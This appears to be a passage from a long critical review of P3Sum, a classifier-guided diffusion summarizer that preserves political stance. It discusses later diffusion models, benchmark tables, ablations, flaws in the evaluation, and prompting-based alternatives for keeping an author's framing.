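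Restricting access to P3Sum's weights would stop casual misuse but not a determined group. The paper gives the formulas and settings, RoBERTa is freely available, and Liu and colleagues ran their experiments on a server with a Tesla V100, a graphics processor from 2017. It is also easier to ask a chatbot for slanted summaries, as Kennedy and colleagues did, so the restriction would remove little of the overall risk. The greater danger is probably that a publisher or browser company sets the target stance for all its users without telling them, which access rules for research weights wouldn't prevent.

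### Guided diffusion since P3Sum

The closest successor is *TESS 2*, a general-purpose model that follows instructions. Tae, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built it from Mistral 7B, a word-by-word model more than fifty times the size of P3Sum's, which they retrained to generate by diffusion. They kept the ±K representation but replaced the classifier with a reward model, which predicts how much people would like an answer. The gradient of the predicted reward adjusts the draft at each step. They also trained the reward model from Mistral so that the tokens would match. A version of P3Sum on this scale would likewise need a new stance classifier.

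Moderate guidance raised TESS 2's score on AlpacaEval, a test of how well a model answers users' requests, by about three points. Much stronger guidance produced nonsense, mostly rows of dashes, which the reward model still scored highly. P3Sum's stance classifier might also give high scores to text that no reader could follow. Beyond 500 steps, TESS 2 began to repeat itself and its AlpacaEval score fell. The same may have happened to P3Sum above 1,000 steps.

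Diffusion looks faster by comparison when the output can be long. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, TESS 2 took 77 seconds to produce a batch of eight answers, while the word-by-word version of Mistral took 480. However, Tae and colleagues ran Mistral without the optimized software that most services use, which they expect would cut its time dramatically. TESS 2 nearly matched Mistral at answering questions about a given passage (85.4 against 86.0) but did far worse on hard reasoning problems (8.4 against 43.3). Summarizing an article is more like the first task, so the reasoning gap may matter less here.

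Other summarizers also use diffusion. *Factuality Guided Diffusion-Based Abstractive Summarization* uses guidance to keep a summary consistent with its source, a property that P3Sum's stance score doesn't check. In *Discrete Diffusion Language Model for Efficient Text Summarization*, Dat, Do and colleagues (2025) work with the tokens themselves instead of adding noise to logits. They report better results than earlier models of this kind on three datasets, including CNN/DailyMail, and much faster generation than word-by-word models. Their result suggests that diffusion summarizers don't have to be as slow as P3Sum, although theirs doesn't steer the output with a classifier, and computing the gradients for that would take more time.

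*Detect, Remask, Repair* (Zou, Horvitz and colleagues, June 2026) uses diffusion to update summaries of events that are still unfolding. Its system finds the passages that new information has made wrong, blanks them out and fills them in again, and leaves the rest unchanged. The same procedure might work for correcting political stance. An editor could then see exactly which words the program had changed, which P3Sum doesn't show because it revises the entire summary at every step.

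## Checking whether the steering works, and at what cost

Liu and colleagues compared P3Sum with six other summarizers on the POLITICS dataset, CNN/DM and XSUM. Three were the older systems T5, BRIO and PEGASUS. The other three were open language models from 2023: Vicuna (7 billion parameters), Falcon (40 billion) and Llama 2 (70 billion). They ran each of the six once with a plain request for a summary and once with an added instruction to respect the article's political bias. The table shows success rates in percent, using the better of the two runs for each of these systems. The last two rows show P3Sum with one component removed.

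| | POLITICS dataset | CNN/DM | XSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 47.29 | 47.13 | 50.53 |
| BRIO | 44.95 | 48.65 | 30.96 |
| PEGASUS | 44.19 | 44.03 | 31.28 |
| Vicuna | 53.52 | 48.07 | 53.19 |
| Falcon | 41.51 | 46.64 | 37.63 |
| Llama 2 | 41.97 | 43.40 | 51.54 |
| P3Sum | 54.36 | 55.32 | 54.75 |
| P3Sum without guidance | 33.66 | 39.53 | 52.44 |
| P3Sum without self-conditioning | 47.36 | 44.61 | 45.95 |

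P3Sum came first on all three datasets, although one of its competitors, Llama 2, is 560 times its size. On CNN/DM, P3Sum scored 55.32, which is 6.7 percentage points above the runner-up, BRIO, at 48.65. The paper's headline figure of 13.7 percent is the relative gain on this dataset. On XSUM the lead over Vicuna was 1.6 points, and on the POLITICS dataset it was 0.8.

Liu and colleagues give no margins of error. With a sample of 500 articles, the number in their audit, chance alone could move a success rate by about 4 points in either direction. If the test were repeated at that size, the lead on CNN/DM would probably hold, but the other two leads might not.

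P3Sum also had the lowest stance distance on the POLITICS dataset and CNN/DM, but Llama 2 and Vicuna had lower distances on XSUM. A full flip between left and right counts double in the stance distance, so subtracting the share of changed labels from the distance gives the share of flips. This works with the distances in the ablation table but not with the halved ones in the main table. On XSUM, P3Sum kept the label slightly more often than Llama 2 with the extra instruction, but by this calculation it flipped the stance of about 20 percent of articles, compared with about 12 percent for Llama 2.

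Some of the competing models' failures had little to do with politics. Given an article about a speech by the Republican congressman Paul Ryan, Falcon produced only an invitation to follow a reporter on Twitter, and Vicuna produced a copyright notice. Liu and colleagues mark both as failures to preserve the stance. These models are also now three years old, and the comparison leaves out GPT-3.5, which was in the audit. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how P3Sum would do against a current model.

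### What the guidance adds

Liu and colleagues removed parts of P3Sum one at a time to find out which ones matter. Without guidance, the success rate fell by 20.7 points on the POLITICS dataset, 15.8 on CNN/DM and 2.3 on XSUM. On the first two, guidance moved P3Sum from last place to first, ahead of every rival. The unguided version's success rate on the POLITICS dataset was 33.66 percent, about what random labels would score. Guidance also cut full flips on that dataset from about 27 to 10 percent.

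On XSUM, guidance mattered much less than self-conditioning (reusing the previous draft). Unguided P3Sum already beat every rival except Vicuna there.

The ablation is good evidence that guidance changes the label, since it removed only the guidance. But the POLITICS classifier both steered the summaries and scored them. Guidance pushes summaries toward whatever wording raises the classifier's score, which a reader may not recognize as left or right. The classifier was trained on articles labeled by outlet, so writing "Mr. Biden", as the New York Times does, might shift a summary's score to the left without changing how it portrays Biden.

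A steering method can score much higher with the classifier that guides it than with an outside one. Han and colleagues used a second classifier to score both their own system and an earlier one, M&M LM. M&M LM produced the intended tone 93.8 percent of the time according to the classifier that guided it, but only 68.6 percent according to the outside one. A gap that large would more than erase P3Sum's lead on CNN/DM. Han and colleagues' own system lost only 5 points on texts of the same length, so the gap for P3Sum could also be small. Liu and colleagues didn't measure it.

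Using the same classifier to steer and check the summaries should also have made the test easier. Under the assumptions used earlier for the audit, classifier errors would limit a perfect but unguided summarizer to a success rate of roughly 59 percent. P3Sum doesn't face that limit, because it only has to produce a summary that the classifier gives the target label. Yet it missed its target about 45 percent of the time. The source article probably limits how far guidance can shift a summary, because the summarizer keeps pulling each draft back towards what it would have written without guidance.

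### What people made of the summaries

Liu and colleagues also had people judge P3Sum's summaries of 150 articles from the POLITICS dataset, 50 each from the left, center and right. The judges found that 59 percent of the summaries kept the article's stance. The rate was highest for left-leaning articles (63 percent) and lowest for center ones (56 percent).

Liu and colleagues conclude that their automatic evaluation is sound because the judges' 59 percent is close to the classifier's 54. But the two averages can be similar even if the judges and the classifier disagree about individual summaries. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would still agree about half the time. The paper doesn't report how often they agreed on the same summary, which would be the useful figure. It also omits who the judges were, their number and their instructions.

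The judges saw no summaries from the other systems or from P3Sum without guidance, so there is no baseline for their 59 percent. T5 might have scored 50 percent or 70. Ratings of the unguided summaries would have been especially useful, because they would show whether people notice the change that the classifier scores as an improvement.

The same judges considered only 49 percent of the summaries factually faithful, a much more serious problem than the small leads in the main comparison. Readers could easily miss this because the main text reports an automatic factuality score of 0.93 out of 1. That score is for CNN/DM, while the human ratings are for the POLITICS dataset, so the articles may explain part of the difference, but most of it probably comes from the automatic checker.

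The checker is *FactKB* (Feng, Balachandran and colleagues, 2023), a RoBERTa model trained on facts from an encyclopedic database and then on summaries that people had labeled factual or not. It is meant to catch mistakes about who did what to whom. In the paper's example, earlier checkers missed a summary's error about the victim in a news story about a zoo elephant that threw a stone and hit a girl. FactKB did better than those checkers on most tests, but its correlation with human judgments on CNN/DM was only about 0.5, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Its training summaries contained the mistakes of earlier summarizers, and a diffusion model may make different ones.

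Liu and colleagues report stance and factuality separately, so the share of summaries that passed both tests is unknown. With pass rates of 59 and 49 percent, it could be from 8 to 49 percent, and it would be 29 percent if the two results were independent. A reader needs both, because a summary that keeps the author's opinion but invents facts still misrepresents the article.

### Two summaries up close

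The paper's main example of success is the article about Joe Biden's election victory, which the dataset labels center. P3Sum's summary, as printed, is "Election returns and exit polls reveal sharp differences between men and women and white". It breaks off before naming the group that white voters differed from. Liu and colleagues praise it for presenting the article's main idea. The classifier labeled it center, perhaps mainly because it contains so little information.

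T5's summary, with its disputed mention of a Republican Senate, was at least complete. The Washington Examiner's *Biden could take office with plenty of pitfalls ahead of 2022* (2020), published a week after the election, quotes the Democratic strategist Brad Bannon in sentences nearly identical to the article's. Bannon expected a Republican Senate "barring a Democratic sweep of special elections in January". This was a reasonable forecast at the time, and the Democrats' later victory in those elections doesn't make the mention an error by T5. If the article in the dataset included Bannon's qualification, however, omitting it was a fault in T5's summary.

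The match also raises a question about the center label. The dataset labels articles by outlet, and this one may well be by Bannon or based on Bannon's comments. If so, a Democratic strategist's analysis counts as center because of where it appeared, and T5's "left" summary might be closer to the author's view than P3Sum's. The classifier's other labels don't inspire much confidence either. It labeled two other summaries as right-leaning: one by BRIO that says Biden must confront the pandemic, rebuild the economy and address climate change, and one by Falcon in which the European Union's foreign policy chief urges governments to help refugees.

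Liu and colleagues also include an example of a failed summary. A left-labeled article criticized Republican leaders for threatening to let everyone's taxes rise unless the rich kept their tax breaks. It explained that President Obama wanted to keep the tax cut for 98 percent of families. P3Sum's summary said that Republican leaders "have been ready to maintain" the tax breaks, which omits the threat. It also described Obama as someone "who has earned less than $250,000". That figure was probably the income limit for families who would keep their tax cut.

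The classifier labeled this summary "right", so even after 1,000 rounds of steering, it ended up on the opposite side from the article. T5 and BRIO both kept the article's "left" label by copying its sentences about the weak case for the tax cuts. Copying makes for dull summaries, but it preserves both the facts and the stance. P3Sum rewrites more freely, and in this case the rewriting damaged both.

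### Similarity to reference summaries

Steering may also lower summary quality, as measured by ROUGE scores. On the version that counts single words shared with a reference summary, P3Sum scored 41.1 on CNN/DM, just above T5 (40.8) but below PEGASUS (42.7) and BRIO (46.2). On the POLITICS dataset it scored 37.5, about ten points below BRIO.

In Liu and colleagues' ablation, P3Sum scored between 0.7 and 1.5 points higher with steering than without it on all three datasets. This is evidence against their suggestion that steering lowers these scores. P3Sum's deficit seems to come from the underlying diffusion summarizer.

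P3Sum's ROUGE score on XSUM, which appears only in an appendix, is 19.2. *BRIO* (2022) reports XSUM scores of 49.1 for BRIO and 47.2 for PEGASUS. Differences in how the two papers calculate ROUGE can't explain a gap of 30 points, since their scores for BRIO on CNN/DM differ by less than 2. P3Sum evidently did not learn to write the single-sentence summaries that XSUM uses as references.

P3Sum's poor imitation of the XSUM references may have helped its success rate. The classifier gave most of those references a different label from their articles, so a summarizer that imitates them well will tend to fail the stance test. BRIO and PEGASUS, which do imitate them well, kept the label only 31 percent of the time. P3Sum did much better even without guidance, so its XSUM result is weak evidence that the steering works.

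The POLITICS dataset has no reference summaries, so Liu and colleagues used summaries written by ChatGPT. They chose ChatGPT over an older GPT-3.5 model because its summaries scored higher on FactKB, a measure of factuality, and were closer to those of the rival summarizers. BRIO, for example, scored 31.1 against the older model's summaries and 47.9 against ChatGPT's. But in the audit, ChatGPT's summaries kept the article's political label only 41 percent of the time. A system built to preserve stance should differ from such references fairly often, so a lower ROUGE score on this dataset isn't necessarily a fault.

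### Asking a language model instead

A simpler alternative to guided diffusion is to ask a language model to keep the author's stance. Liu and colleagues tried this by adding one sentence to the prompt: "You should always respect the political bias in the original article."

The effects were mixed. Llama 2's success rate rose by 8.5 points on XSUM, barely changed on CNN/DM and fell by 1.8 on the POLITICS dataset. Vicuna gained 5.4 points on CNN/DM and lost 7.2 on XSUM. Liu and colleagues suspect that language models struggle to understand what it means to preserve a political opinion. But much of the change in the language models' scores may simply be noise. The extra sentence also shifted the scores of T5, BRIO and PEGASUS, older systems that were not designed to follow such instructions, by between −5.3 and +5.9 points.

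The test also favored P3Sum, because its guidance specifies a target stance (left, center or right), while the models given the instruction had to work out the stance themselves. Newer models can produce a stance when it is named, as Grok 4 usually did in work by Kennedy and colleagues. But a model told which stance to take may exaggerate a mild lean, and a three-way label wouldn't reveal it.

Liscio and colleagues tried more detailed instructions. They were interested in moral framing, meaning language that presents something as right or wrong, which overlaps with political stance but isn't the same. Their articles came from a collection in which people had marked the morally loaded words. They compared five ways of requesting a summary of up to 200 words:

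- A plain request for a summary.
- A request to preserve the author's moral framing.
- A request to list the morally loaded words first and then keep as many as possible.
- A request to keep the words that people had marked.
- A request to keep the words that a trained classifier had found.

For the Riverton article, such a list might include "forced" or "unfair", if the author had used those words about the tenants. Eight media and communication researchers rated Llama 3 70B's summaries of 24 articles from 1 to 5 for how well they preserved the framing. Summaries made with the plain request averaged 2.83, and those made with the classifier's word list averaged 3.96. Asking the model to keep the framing raised the average to 3.46, also significantly better than the plain request. The four methods that mentioned framing did not differ significantly from one another in this small sample.

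Crowd workers saw a smaller improvement. They highlighted passages they considered morally framed in 60 articles, then rated how well each summary preserved them. The average rating rose from 3.15 with the plain request to 3.40 with the classifier's list. This time the simple request to preserve framing (3.22) was not significantly better than the plain one. Summaries written from the classifier's list were about 20 words longer than the plain ones, which gave them more room to preserve framing, but length barely correlated with the crowd's ratings.

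The classifier's F1 score for finding loaded words was only 47 out of 100, but Llama 3 scored 22 when it made its own list. Using the list had little effect on automatic scores for factual faithfulness. Neither those scores nor the number of marked words each summary kept correlated significantly with the crowd's ratings of framing. Summaries made with lists that people had marked kept more of the marked words than those made with the classifier's lists, yet the crowd rated the two about equally, so counting words is a poor substitute for asking readers.

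Some instructions led the model to add moral framing that the article didn't contain. When the experts explained their ratings, 23 percent of their comments on summaries where the model listed the words itself were about such additions, compared with 14 percent for the simple request and about 2 percent for the classifier's list. One summary called a revelation "a blow for the Trump campaign", a judgment missing from the article. A model instructed to preserve an author's opinion may add one where the author was neutral.

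Liscio and colleagues, who presented this work at the Conference on Language Modeling in October 2025, also worry that preserved framing can reinforce stereotypes. They propose showing readers a framed summary and a neutral one together. In the Riverton case, readers would see the summary about the tenants next to the one that reports only the vote and the 3 percent cap. This seems a better answer to the dispute over neutrality than choosing one version for everybody, because readers can see the author's slant by comparing the two, although reading both takes twice as long.

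### A checklist for evaluating such a system

A convincing test of P3Sum or a successor would need four things:

- **A separate classifier for scoring.** It should come from different training data than the one that steers. If the score drops sharply, the system has learned to please its guide.
- **Human ratings of every system.** Raters should judge the rivals and an unguided version as well, without knowing which system wrote which summary. The results should include the raters' own politics and how often they agreed.
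- **Facts and stance judged together.** The main result should be the share of summaries that pass both tests. Xia and colleagues came close in their study of AI browsers, where they measured both on the same summaries, though they reported the results separately.
- **The classifier's error rate on summaries.** Its accuracy on full articles is not enough. If the error rate is around 25 percent, people would need to label roughly 300 summaries to measure it to within 5 points.
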